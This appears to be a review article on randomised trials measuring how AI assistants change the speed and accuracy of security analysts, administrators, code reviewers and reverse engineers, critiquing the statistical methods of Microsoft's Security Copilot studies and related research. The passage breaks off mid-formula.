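# Human Uplift Studies of Defenders Using AI Assistants

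## What a defender uplift study is and what it measures

A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI system's help to how well similar people do it without. Uplift is how much access to the system changes people's performance, relative to a stated comparison. Defender uplift is this change on tasks that protect systems or people, such as sorting suspicious emails or tracing an outbreak, and attacker uplift is the change on tasks that would harm systems or people.

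The term "uplift" is a little misleading, because uplift can be zero or negative if AI access doesn't help people or makes them do worse. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label and prefers the neutral "treatment effect". For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such studies. They call "uplift" a misnomer but keep it because it has become the standard term in policy debates.

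### Who the defenders are

Many defenders work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and handles alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes the routine at one SOC where most analysts are university students. When an alert comes in, an analyst gathers evidence from security tools and logs, decides whether the activity is harmless or needs to go to someone more senior, and writes up the decision in a ticket. This is called triage, which means deciding quickly which alerts or reports deserve investigation. It takes written procedures and local knowledge of the organisation's users, systems and recurring alarms. An outsider in a laboratory trial does not have that local knowledge.

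When a security alert turns out to be real, incident responders work out how the intruder got in, read the scripts the intruder ran, shut off access and write up what happened. Code reviewers check software changes before release for mistakes an attacker could exploit, such as trusting whatever a user types. Outbreak investigators interview patients, record who fell ill, when, and after what exposure, and use the pattern to find the source. Staff at synthetic DNA companies compare each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, a plan that includes wider access to AI for qualified defenders, also covers threat detection, diagnostics and medical countermeasures.

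In most of these jobs, nearly every item a defender reviews is harmless, and a missed threat does far more harm than a false alarm. Both facts affect how researchers score a trial.

### How a trial works

The strongest design is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns participants by chance to work with or without the AI tool being tested. Those without it form the control group. The other resources they may use vary between studies, from ordinary security software to the open internet.

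Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts the phishing emails (fraudulent messages meant to steal passwords or plant malicious software) that employees report to their SOC. Bono recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company and split them by chance into three groups:

- The control group, 52 people, got a queue of emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
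- The "aware" group, 56 people, got a queue with the emails that the agent judged malicious at the front. They also saw the agent's verdict, a short reason for it and a note on how often such verdicts are right.
- The "blind" group, 59 people, got the same reordered queue without knowing that an AI system had sorted it.

The blind group separates the value of a sorted queue from the value of the agent's advice. Sorting mattered more, and Bono attributes over three quarters of the productivity gain to analysts skipping emails the agent had cleared.

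Each analyst judged 25 emails, which Bono drew from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had classed 11 of the 93 as malicious. For each email, the analysts had to review screenshots, text and disarmed attachments and choose "malicious" or "non-malicious" under time pressure, and they could not go back. A correct "malicious" earned four points and a correct "non-malicious" earned one point. Part of the pay depended on speed and accuracy. The AI agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono attached wrong verdicts with plausible reasons to a few emails in each queue to test whether analysts would catch its errors.

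Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a tool differ from those who don't. If a SOC offers an assistant and its most motivated analysts adopt it, they will probably outperform their colleagues even if the assistant doesn't help. Random assignment doesn't depend on motivation, experience or any other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. With enough participants, the groups are therefore similar on average, and a gap larger than chance would produce must come from what the researchers gave only one group.

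Randomised trials of AI have some problems that drug trials mostly avoid. Unlike patients given a sugar pill, analysts know whether they have a chatbot, and expectations alone can change how hard people work. Researchers can at least hide the groups from whoever grades the answers. Control participants can also cheat by using a chatbot. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that control patients in a drug trial can rarely get hold of the drug, whereas chatbots are easy to get. The interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, or an amnesty after the session in which participants admit to cheating without penalty and the researchers drop their data. In a study that runs for months, the developer may also update the AI system partway through, so that early and late participants in effect use different tools.

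Recruitment is another limit, because results apply most safely to people like the participants. One interviewee wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because of cost.

### Measuring accuracy and time

In an invented trial, 100 analysts with the tool and 100 without it each answer one question about an incident. The assisted group gets 52 right and the control group gets 40, a gain of 12 percentage points, or 30% in relative terms. Some papers give an odds ratio instead. The odds are right answers divided by wrong ones, so they are 52/48 (1.08) with the tool and 40/60 (0.67) without it, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.63. Odds ratios are common because the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes produces them. This one is easy to misread as meaning that assisted analysts were 63% more likely to be right, when they were 30% more likely.

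The same improvement can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is reported as a relative change or in percentage points. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) reported that professionals with Microsoft's security assistant were 7% more accurate than those without it. On the study's 15-point scale, the scores were 9.74 with the assistant and 9.07 without it, a difference of about 4.5 percentage points.

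Any two groups of 100 people would differ somewhat by chance. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain this makes the measured effect. If researchers repeated a trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. For the invented trial, the interval runs from about −2 to +26 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both a useless tool and an excellent one. With 400 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 5 and 19. Many researchers also report a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool made no difference, and by custom they call a result significant when it falls below 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a threshold of 0.005 when a claim about AI's effects is new. The 7% gain among Microsoft's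 professionals had a p-value of 0.04, which meets only the customary threshold.

A 23% cut in time per task means about 30% more tasks an hour. If a ten-minute task now takes 7.7 minutes, a person can do 7.8 an hour instead of six. Edelman and colleagues found a 23.1% saving among their professionals, a figure that depends on a statistical model as well as on timing. Raw times can mislead because, in their companion trial of novices, many control participants seem to have given up and guessed, which takes very little time and makes the unassisted group look fast. In both trials, the researchers used the control group to estimate how long people take to reach a given accuracy, predicted how long that group would have needed to match the assisted group's accuracy, and compared the prediction with the time the assisted group took.

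Asking people how much time they saved is a poor substitute for measuring it against a control group. Novices with the assistant estimated that it saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only five minutes longer. Part of that gap comes from the people who gave up, but *Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024) reported the same pattern for ordinary office tasks, where users estimated a saving of 36 minutes and the measured saving was 12.

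Working security teams usually track mean time to resolution (MTTR), the average time from opening an incident to closing it. A few very long incidents can dominate this average. If nine incidents take an hour each and one takes 91 hours, the mean is ten hours, even though most took one. MTTR also falls when analysts close incidents too early.

### Measuring how well people sort

Plain accuracy misleads when most items are harmless. Suppose an analyst reads 100 reported emails, of which 10 are malicious:

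| | Really malicious | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as malicious | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Passed as harmless | 2 | 82 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The analyst judged 90 of the 100 emails correctly, but marking every email as safe would also get 90 right. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are malicious, here 8 of 16, or 50%. Recall is the share of malicious items that get flagged, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or 0.62. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so flagging every email would give an F1 of only 0.18, despite a recall of 100%, because precision would be 10%.

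The unaided professionals in Bono's trial caught most of the attacks, but more than half of their alarms were false, with an average recall of 0.79 and precision of 0.42. Their F1 was 0.53, against 0.93 for analysts with the agent. The assisted score combines the analysts' judgement on emails that the agent flagged with the agent's own verdicts on the rest, and all the agent's verdicts in the trial were correct. When Bono recalculated with an agent whose precision and recall were both 80%, closer to its usual performance, the assisted F1 dropped to 0.77 and recall was no better than the control group's.

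### Studies without random assignment

Companies often cannot or will not randomly assign access to a new product. Researchers may then look for a natural experiment, a real event that gives some groups access and not others, such as a staged roll-out, and study it as if it were a trial. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought staged roll-outs were underused, since companies can rarely give a new tool to everyone at once anyway.

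The standard method for such cases is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that got a tool with the change in a group that did not. For example, MTTR might fall from 10 hours to 6 at firms that adopt an assistant, and from 10 to 9 over the same months at firms that don't, perhaps because that season's attacks were simpler. The estimated effect of the assistant is the four-hour improvement at the first group minus the one-hour improvement at the second, or three hours. Without the assistant, the adopters would presumably have reached 9 hours too, so their MTTR is a third lower than it would have been. A plain before-and-after comparison would have given a 40% reduction.

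The method depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool, which no data can prove. Researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand, but if a firm hires five analysts in the same month it buys an AI assistant, the assistant will still look better than it is.

### Two origins

Uplift studies became known as tests of whether AI helps attackers. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024) defined human uplift evaluations as tests of what bad actors could do with an AI system compared with existing tools such as internet search. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a trial of 100 biologists and students, in which access to GPT-4 as well as the internet led to small gains that were not statistically significant. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues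 discussed with interviewees tested for this kind of misuse.

Defender trials grew mostly out of research on workplace productivity. Edelman presented Microsoft's security trial in a slide deck from the office of the company's chief economist, alongside experiments on meeting summaries and on whether AI-written emails sound like their supposed author. The full paper cites earlier trials with programmers, customer-support agents and professional writers as its models. Productivity researchers want to know how much time the average worker saves on a routine job, while misuse researchers want to know whether AI lets someone succeed who would otherwise have failed. In misuse research, a rare success may matter more than the average.

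Researchers and security firms draw different conclusions from the defender results. Some think AI assistants make security staff faster and more accurate, while others think they mainly help novices and do little for experts. A more radical view is that AI systems working alone now outperform the experts who use them, which would make the assisted team the wrong thing to test. Others accept the defenders' gains but argue that attackers gain at least as much. Much of the disagreement is about method: what the control group may use, how far to trust trials that vendors run on their own products, and whether gains in a laboratory carry over to working teams. It is also unclear whether finding flaws faster makes software safer, and whether results from computer security apply to public health. The hardest problem may be that defender trials mostly report time saved while attacker trials mostly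 report success rates, so calculating the net effect requires further assumptions.

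## The case that AI assistants make security staff faster and more accurate

Most of the optimists' evidence comes from Microsoft, where the economists James Bono, Ben Edelman and their colleagues have run a series of trials on the company's security products. They base their case on random assignment and on consistent results across novices, professionals and administrators, who worked faster without becoming less accurate. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, also cite similar results from other jobs. With an AI assistant, programmers finished a task in 55.8% less time, professional writers took 40% less time, and customer-support agents resolved 14% more issues an hour. Bono and Xu therefore think gains in security work are partly to be expected.

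Microsoft's marketing goes further. The 2025 brochure *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* claims that the company's assistant makes novice analysts "objectively better at their jobs". The infographic *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot* calls the results for professionals "astounding".

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts using another vendor's AI platform finished investigations 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurately than analysts without it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI can transform American cyber defence if organisations adopt it quickly, but concedes that the strongest results still come from controlled or pilot settings.

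### The Security Copilot trials

Security Copilot is an AI assistant inside Defender XDR, Microsoft's software for viewing and investigating attacks on a company's computers, email and accounts. Edelman and colleagues tested it in two trials. In October 2023 they recruited 149 novices to stand in for interns and new hires, requiring no security expertise and paying the going rate for basic IT skills. In December 2023 and January 2024 they recruited 147 professionals, 110 of whom had at least five years' experience, through a staffing agency that supplies security workers to Microsoft and other large companies. The researchers mention no bonus for speed or accuracy in either trial.

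Everyone worked in a copy of Defender XDR that the researchers had filled with two simulated attacks. One was a ransomware attack, in which the intruder moved from machine to machine and spread malicious files through ordinary Microsoft tools. The other was email fraud, in which the intruder took over an employee's inbox, sent deceptive messages from it and deleted the sent copies. Half the participants, chosen by chance, also had Copilot. All of them did four tasks:

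- **Script analysis:** multiple-choice questions about what the attacker's scripts did.
- **Incident report:** multiple-choice questions about the facts of the attack.
- **Response:** multiple-choice questions about the right steps to contain and repair the damage.
- **Incident summary:** a short essay on what had happened. Security experts listed 15 key facts that a good summary should contain, and a language model counted how many each essay included.

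Each of the three multiple-choice tasks was worth five points, for a total of 15. In the table, "n.s." means the time difference was not significant at the 0.05 level, and all times are adjusted for accuracy.

| | Novices: score with / without Copilot | Novices: time | Professionals: score with / without Copilot | Professionals: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis | 3.84 / 2.87 | 22.0% faster | 3.97 / 3.54 | 10.1% faster (n.s.) |
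| Incident report | 3.59 / 2.88 | 16.7% faster | 3.13 / 3.15 | 20.5% faster |
| Response | 3.87 / 2.70 | 19.2% faster (n.s.) | 2.97 / 2.95 | 26.3% slower |
| Summary (facts out of 15) | 10.61 / 5.89 | 28.5% faster (n.s.) | 6.95 / 4.67 | 46.2% faster |
| Overall | 9.67 / 7.15 | 25.9% faster | 9.74 / 9.07 | 23.1% faster |

The novices' accuracy result is the strongest in the table. They gained 2.5 points out of 15, or about 17 percentage points, and improved on every task. This is the 35% relative improvement that Microsoft advertises. Novices with Copilot scored higher than professionals without it, although the professionals were working without their normal equipment.

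The professionals' 7% gain is less robust. It came entirely from script analysis, since the groups differed by 0.02 points on the other two multiple-choice tasks. The three task averages also don't add up to the overall score. They sum to 10.07 with Copilot and 9.64 without, a gain of 4.5%. Edelman and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. They excluded anyone who scored below random guessing, and if they applied that rule task by task, each task's average would cover slightly different people. Excluding people because of their results can upset the balance that random assignment creates. Here it probably understated Copilot's benefit, because people without help are more likely to score below chance and be excluded.

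The professionals' speed gain is larger and more consistent, except on the response task, where those with Copilot took 26% longer. Edelman and colleagues attribute this to loading time, since Copilot often needed more than 20 seconds to open and response was by far the shortest task. A faster product would remove that delay, but loading time does not explain why Copilot failed to improve the professionals' answers on how to respond, arguably the most important decision in an incident.

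The smaller figures need some caution because the paper's text and tables disagree. Edelman and colleagues write that the two groups' time savings differed by at most five percentage points on every task except response, but their tables show gaps of 12 points on script analysis and 18 on summaries. They also give the professionals' overall saving as 22% in the text and 23.1% in the table.

### Time saved at equal accuracy

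To adjust times for accuracy, the researchers estimate how long the control group would have needed to match the assisted group's score. Bono and Xu give the formula. They fit a straight line to the control group's results,

T = α + β × A,

where T is a person's time, A is that person's accuracy score, and β is the number of extra minutes that go with each extra point. They put the assisted group's average score into the line, read off the predicted time, and subtract the time the assisted group took.

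Suppose the line is T = 20 + 4A, where T is time in minutes and A is the score in points. Control participants average 7 points in 48 minutes, while assisted participants average 9.5 points in 45 minutes, a raw saving of three minutes. On this line, the control group would need 20 + 4 × 9.5 = 58 minutes to reach 9.5 points, so the adjusted saving is 13 minutes, or 22%.

The adjustment is reasonable in principle, but it depends on β, which comes from comparing different people and doesn't show what happens when the same person spends longer. In the novice trial, the control participants who apparently gave up and guessed finished quickly with low scores. They make the line steeper, so each extra point seems to take more minutes and the assistant looks faster. The opposite happened on the multiple-choice questions in Bono and Xu's trial. Control participants who knew the answer replied at once,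 while those who didn't know spent time searching and gained little. Slower people were therefore less accurate, and β came out negative, which taken literally means that the control group could have scored higher by hurrying.

The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. The researchers calculate them with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random samples drawn from the study's own participants. They resample only the control group, so the intervals leave out chance variation in the assisted group's average time and score.

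Neither problem makes it likely that the true saving is zero. The professionals' saving was estimated from 147 people, most of them experienced, who had less reason than the novices to give up. But the 26% and 23% are estimates from a model, and they are not enough reason for a company to expect to get a quarter of its analysts' time back.

### What the tasks and the grader rewarded

Each of the four tasks corresponds to a feature of Security Copilot: the script analyser, incident report, guided response and incident summary. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that Copilot is good at helping analysts figure something out, and ask whether it is as good at "figuring out what needs figuring out". They think the incident report task offers some evidence that it is, because it draws on the whole incident, but the professionals' accuracy did not improve on that task.

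The professionals also worked without their usual tools. A working analyst may use dozens, but participants in the trial had only Defender XDR and, for half of them, Copilot. This probably enlarges the measured gain, since Copilot may have supplied some of what an analyst's own scripts and search tools normally would.

The largest gains were in the written summaries, but these are the weakest evidence. Participants could paste Copilot's own summary into the answer box unchanged. The grader, a language model, counted key facts but was not asked to check for unsupported claims, so a summary with ten true facts and three invented ones would have got the same content score as one with just the ten true facts. Without AI, novices included more key facts than professionals (5.89 versus 4.67), although the professionals surely understood the incidents better. They may have written less, but either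 way, the number of facts is a doubtful measure of a summary's quality.

Invented or wrong claims were a problem for models of that period. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 50 real incidents that Google's security team had investigated in 2022 and 2023. Eighteen of the company's analysts, 12 of them with more than ten years' experience, read the case files and chose between the model's summary and one written by a colleague. Across 211 comparisons, they found factual errors in the model's summary in 42% of cases and important details missing in 35%. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a different model from the one inside Copilot, so the rate may not carry over, but the result shows how much a grader can miss by only counting facts.

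The same study provides some of the better evidence for AI assistance. Kramer and colleagues asked analysts to correct and finish the model's drafts, then had two analysts who were not involved in the earlier stages compare the results with the original summaries. These judges preferred the AI-assisted version in 77% of cases and the original in 11%. They were experts assessing real incidents, and they had the chance to notice mistakes. The comparison is still slightly biased towards the assisted version, because colleagues wrote the originals during an ordinary working day, while the people who edited the drafts knew they were in a study.

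### Trials with administrators

After testing people who investigate attacks, Microsoft ran trials with people who maintain the settings that prevent them. Bono and Xu tested Security Copilot on 181 freelance IT administrators hired through Upwork, an online marketplace. The work was meant to take about two hours. Participants earned $70 for an honest attempt, and the top tenth, ranked by speed percentile multiplied by accuracy percentile, earned $130. Participants' experience varied widely, and 93 had less than a year in device management.

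The administrators worked in a simulated small company. They diagnosed failed sign-ins, explained how a device policy would affect users, and worked out why a laptop broke the company's rules. Control participants could use anything except Copilot, and a quarter of them used other AI tools, mostly ChatGPT.

With Copilot, administrators scored 6.97 out of 11 on average, against 5.18 without it. That is 34.5% more in relative terms and 16 percentage points in absolute terms. Adjusted for accuracy, they took 29.8% less time. The averages conceal large differences between kinds of question:

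| Kind of question | Points available | With Copilot | Without | Time with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | 3 | 1.66 | 0.67 | 61% less |
| Select all that apply | 4 | 3.30 | 2.71 | 24% less |
| Multiple choice | 4 | 2.01 | 1.80 (n.s.) | 25% more |

More than half of the total gain came from the free-response questions, which carried 3 of the 11 points. A language model graded these too, by the share of key facts present, so adding a false statement would apparently not lower the score. The gain on "select all that apply" questions is harder to dismiss, because those have fixed right answers that left no room for lenient grading.

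Bono and Xu conclude that Copilot helps most with combining information from several places and least with picking one answer from a short list. This fits the earlier trial, in which professionals saved the most time on the essay and lost time on the quick response questions. The finding is more useful to a manager than either headline average because the manager can use it to decide which tasks justify having the tool.

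Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested a more autonomous system, an agent that reviews a company's conditional access policies and suggests changes to an administrator. These policies are rules about who may sign in to what and under which conditions, such as requiring a second proof of identity. Companies accumulate hundreds of them, and gaps between them let intruders in.

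The researchers again recruited through Upwork, this time 162 people with experience of managing identities and sign-ins, 129 of whom had more than three years of it. Pay ran from $35 for an honest attempt to $85 for the best tenth. Each participant did four tasks, worth one point each:

- **Merging policies:** find two overlapping rules that could become one.
- **Missing baselines:** compare the company's rules with a standard list for "Zero Trust" (the principle of checking every request for access, even from inside the company) and identify the gaps. The score was an F1 score.
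- **Phased roll-out:** plan the order in which groups of staff should come under a new rule, starting with small, low-risk groups. A language model graded the plans.
- **Adding users:** find new employees whom the existing rules don't cover.

| Task | With agent | Without agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging policies | 0.60 | 0.44 | 60% |
| Missing baselines | 0.46 | 0.15 | 31% |
| Phased roll-out | 0.85 | 0.72 | 37% |
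| Adding users | 0.76 | 0.49 | 45% |
| Total (out of 4) | 2.66 | 1.80 | 43% |

The total is 48% higher with the agent. The raw times were 40 minutes with it and 62 without, a saving of 35%, which rises to 43% after adjusting for accuracy. Because the adjustment adds only modestly to an already large saving, this result is more robust than the time saving for novices in the Security Copilot trial.

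Microsoft's claim that administrators become up to "204% more accurate" at spotting missing policies comes from the missing-baselines result. The percentage is so large because the control group did so badly. Its F1 of 0.15 is close to failure, and the assisted group's 0.46 is still poor. Control participants spent only four and a half minutes on the task on average, so many may have decided it wasn't worth the effort, especially as speed raised their pay. Someone responsible for a real company's sign-in rules would presumably have spent longer on it.

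As with Security Copilot, the four tasks are the four things that the agent does. The researchers scored people's policy merging with the same test that Microsoft uses to check the agent's own output. They note that, by chance, the agent group had more people with over three years' experience (66 of 79, against 63 of 83 in the control group), but say that the results don't depend on this.

The most serious omission, which Bono and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not measure over-reliance, where people accept a wrong answer from the AI that they would have caught unaided. They also don't report how often the agent's suggestions were wrong. If the suggestions were nearly always right, the trial measured how much people gain from good advice. An administrator who approves a bad rule could lock staff out or leave an opening for attackers, and the size of that risk is unknown. Microsoft's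 later phishing trial, in which analysts with an AI agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, did include planted errors.

### Felt and measured savings

Most companies can't run a randomised trial, so they ask their staff whether the tool saves time. These trials give a good idea of how far to trust the answers. The novices estimated that they saved 38 minutes, but the measured gap was five. Edelman and colleagues partly defend the novices, who may have been estimating how long equally good work would have taken them without help, rather than how long the control group took.

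The administrators' trial makes that defence less convincing. Bono and Xu estimated that Copilot saved about 18 minutes with accuracy held constant, which is the comparison the novices were supposedly making. Even so, 64.5% of the administrators with Copilot thought it had saved them more than 20 minutes, and 41.9% thought it had saved more than 30.

People may be mistaking easier work for faster work. On a scale of 0 to 100, administrators with Copilot rated the work 21 for "draining", against 37 for those without it, and they also reported much less effort. The two groups felt almost equally effective, at 88.3 and 87.9, although the Copilot group had scored a third higher. People in this trial noticed the drop in effort far more clearly than the improvement in their results.

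Making the work less draining matters in a job with high turnover and constant alerts, and 97% of the professionals wanted Copilot again next time. But Edelman and colleagues go too far when they conclude that participants "can feel how much more productive they are", because the novices' estimates were off by a factor of about seven. Surveys in which security teams report hours saved are therefore weak support for the optimists' case, which has to rest on measured results.

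### How much the older results still matter

The 2023 and 2024 trials are now dated. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists the Security Copilot tested as an assistant built on GPT-4 and classes the results as a vendor's unblinded evaluation of its own product. Today's models are far stronger. CSIS describes how Anthropic's Mythos, a model from spring 2026, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in long-standing, essential software. *Microsoft's Latest Security Play* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft is launching Project Perception, a security platform that runs a group of specialised AI agents, three years after it introduced Security Copilot.

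Optimists can fairly argue that figures from older trials understate how much AI now helps defenders, since a stronger model should make fewer mistakes on the same tasks. But a new trial might not show a bigger gap between the AI-assisted and control groups, because control participants can use better chatbots too. And if the AI does nearly all of the work, the outcome may depend mainly on whether people catch its remaining errors, which the older trials barely tested.

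New trials comparing security analysts or incident responders with and without AI could settle this, but none appears to have come out in 2026. The closest studies answer other questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) is a controlled experiment on triage that compares four ways of explaining an AI system's advice, so it can show which explanation works best but not how much the advice helps analysts. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts used an AI companion on real alerts, but they chose which alerts to bring to it, and the researchers changed its instructions and underlying model during the study. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on the views of working security staff, many of whom found language models very useful for making sense of unfamiliar logs and systems under time pressure.

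The clearest recent result comes from people who build defences. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants wrote code using standard security libraries, with or without GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. The harder task used OAuth, a common way to let one application act on a user's behalf in another. With the assistant, 20 of 22 people produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time was 23 minutes instead of 62. Everyone succeeded on an easier task, and the assistant cut the time from 26 minutes to 14. These figures count working code, which can still be insecure.

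## The case that AI helps novices most and experts little

Skill levelling is the pattern in which AI improves the performance of weaker performers more than that of stronger ones. The Security Copilot trials fit it, since novices gained about 17 percentage points in accuracy and professionals fewer than five. If the pattern is general, a security manager can learn little from a trial's average gain, because it depends on how many beginners the researchers recruited. The same tool might do almost nothing for a team of veterans.

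The reasoning also applies outside security. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, describes a person's performance with AI as depending on what the person can already do, what information the AI supplies and how well the person can use it. Beginners know little, so the information adds a lot. They may also have the most to lose, because relying on AI can replace the independent effort that builds expertise.

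Professional code reviewers are a good test of this view. Çalikli and Bacchelli, who studied 150 people reviewing code for security problems, note that developers often miss even common, easily detected flaws. Professional reviewers therefore have plenty of room to improve, and if AI doesn't help them, it isn't because they were already near perfect.

### Code review with and without a model

Controlled experiments on security review are few and small. Dozono, Gasiba and Stocco (2024), in *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment*, built a plug-in that checks code for flaws as a developer works and tested it on 22 professional developers. Those with the plug-in were twice as accurate as the control group at naming the type of flaw, and took about half the time (the paper also reports 60% less). Although the participants were professionals, the result may still fit the pattern of AI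 helping novices most, because a good programmer can know little about security. Most programmers lack the reference knowledge needed to match a flaw to its entry in a standard catalogue, and a language model has it.

Dozono and colleagues also tested models without human users on 378 pieces of code, half of them flawed. With the best instructions, GPT-4o caught 97% of the flawed pieces, and 72% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply false alarms on about 38% of the harmless pieces. If only one piece in a hundred were flawed, which is closer to ordinary work, the same error rates would produce about 38 false alarms for every real flaw.

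In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot in which eight PhD students each repaired four flawed programs, two with a small OpenAI model and two without. They used hidden tests to catch "fake fixes", patches that pass the visible checks for normal behaviour but leave the flaw in place. The students averaged 13.8 minutes with the model and 15.6 without it. Eight of 16 assisted repairs passed all the security tests, against seven of 16 unassisted ones, and both fake fixes were unassisted. The difference of one repair is not statistically meaningful, and the researchers plan a trial with 60 freelancers.

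*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) measured far more, though it tested general code quality rather than security. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, and about a quarter to a third were errors. The 29 participants, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, reviewed programs under up to three conditions: alone, with a review written by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote those complete reviews themselves and presented them as AI output.

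| | Alone | With GPT-4 review | With complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Mean time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

These professionals did not find more of the planted problems when they had the GPT-4 review. Their reviews were longer with it, but two outside developers rated the extra problems GPT-4 had raised as less serious than the planted ones. The time differences were not statistically significant. With only 24 reviews per condition, the trial could have missed a real effect. The estimated odds ratio for finding a planted problem with the GPT-4 review was 1.0, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.

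### How a list narrows attention

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and people working alone found about half. If reviewers had kept everything useful in the GPT-4 review and searched for the rest as well as they did alone, they would have found roughly 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5). Reviewers with GPT-4's help found 50%, only 8 percentage points more than the GPT-4 reviews alone.

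Part of the shortfall may arise because the problems GPT-4 missed are also harder for people to find. But the comments suggest that attention matters too. Reviewers working alone commented on different parts of the same program, while those who started from a GPT-4 review mostly stayed on the lines it named. A reviewer given a list has to read and judge each item, and nothing shows which problems are missing, so the job can feel finished at the end of the list. GPT-4 missed, for example, a serious bug in a number converter that used base 8 instead of 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

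Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have read the code themselves. This saves no time, but it keeps their search independent.

An AI review tool is most dangerous for security when it comments on the wrong things. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested the review feature of Microsoft's programming assistant on code with known flaws. It often missed serious ones, such as SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands into a web form, and mostly commented on style and typing errors. A reviewer guided by those comments would fix minor errors and leave the serious flaws in the product.

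### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders use it to understand malicious software, and attackers use it to look for weaknesses in commercial products, so the results matter to both.

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) compared 24 self-described novices, who had two years' experience on average, with 24 self-described experts, who had six. Each participant worked on two programs of 400 to 500 lines that the researchers had designed with a team of specialists. One program imitated a server that takes commands over a network, and the other an encrypted file store. Participants had to explain in writing how to access a secret file. Each person had a language model for one of the two programs, chosen at random.

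Participants could not run the programs. They all examined them in IDA Pro, a standard tool that turns a program's machine code back into something resembling source code. On the assisted program, they could also ask a model to summarise a function (a self-contained block of the program), suggest better names, recognise known algorithms or look for vulnerabilities, and could chat with it freely. The models were from 2024, with GPT-4o as the default.

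Two researchers graded each explanation from 0 to 8, with one point for each of seven facts and one for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 753 of 768 points. The main measure was the understanding rate, the score divided by the minutes spent. For example, four points in 50 minutes is a rate of 0.08.

Novices' average rate rose from 0.04 without the model to 0.07 with it, a 98% improvement when calculated from the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). Experts averaged 0.08 without the model, and their small gain with it was not significant. Novices with the model did not differ significantly from experts, whether or not the experts had it too. Basque and colleagues conclude that the model brought novices up to expert level.

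That conclusion is too strong. With 24 people in each group, a study can easily miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't show that the groups are equal. The researchers also give the novices' unassisted rate as 0.04 in one place and 0.06 in another, and if 0.06 is right, the gain is about 17%. The rate also mixes depth with speed, so a person who finds three easy facts in 20 minutes scores higher than one who solves the whole problem in an hour.

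Novices also benefited unevenly, which the average doesn't show. The researchers ranked everyone by their rate on the assisted program, and novices made up five of the top ten and nine of the bottom ten. The top ten asked about half as many questions per function as the bottom ten, and nine of the top ten asked all their questions on their first look at a function. Asking questions up front could be a good habit to teach, but people who understand a function quickly also have less reason to come back to it.

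### Why experts gain less

The model helped most with knowledge that experts have and novices lack. It correctly named 85% of the functions that used well-known algorithms, while people named 66%. On the rest, where textbook knowledge didn't apply, it got 57% right and people got 65%, a difference that was not significant. Experts with the model finished four standard functions about two and a half times as fast as experts without it, but they took at least three times as long on two functions with unusual logic, so the time saved and lost roughly cancelled out.

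A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a person who works alone needs T minutes for a question, reading and checking the model's answer takes C minutes, and the answer is right with probability p. If the person starts again whenever the answer is wrong, the average time with the model is

C + (1 − p) × T,

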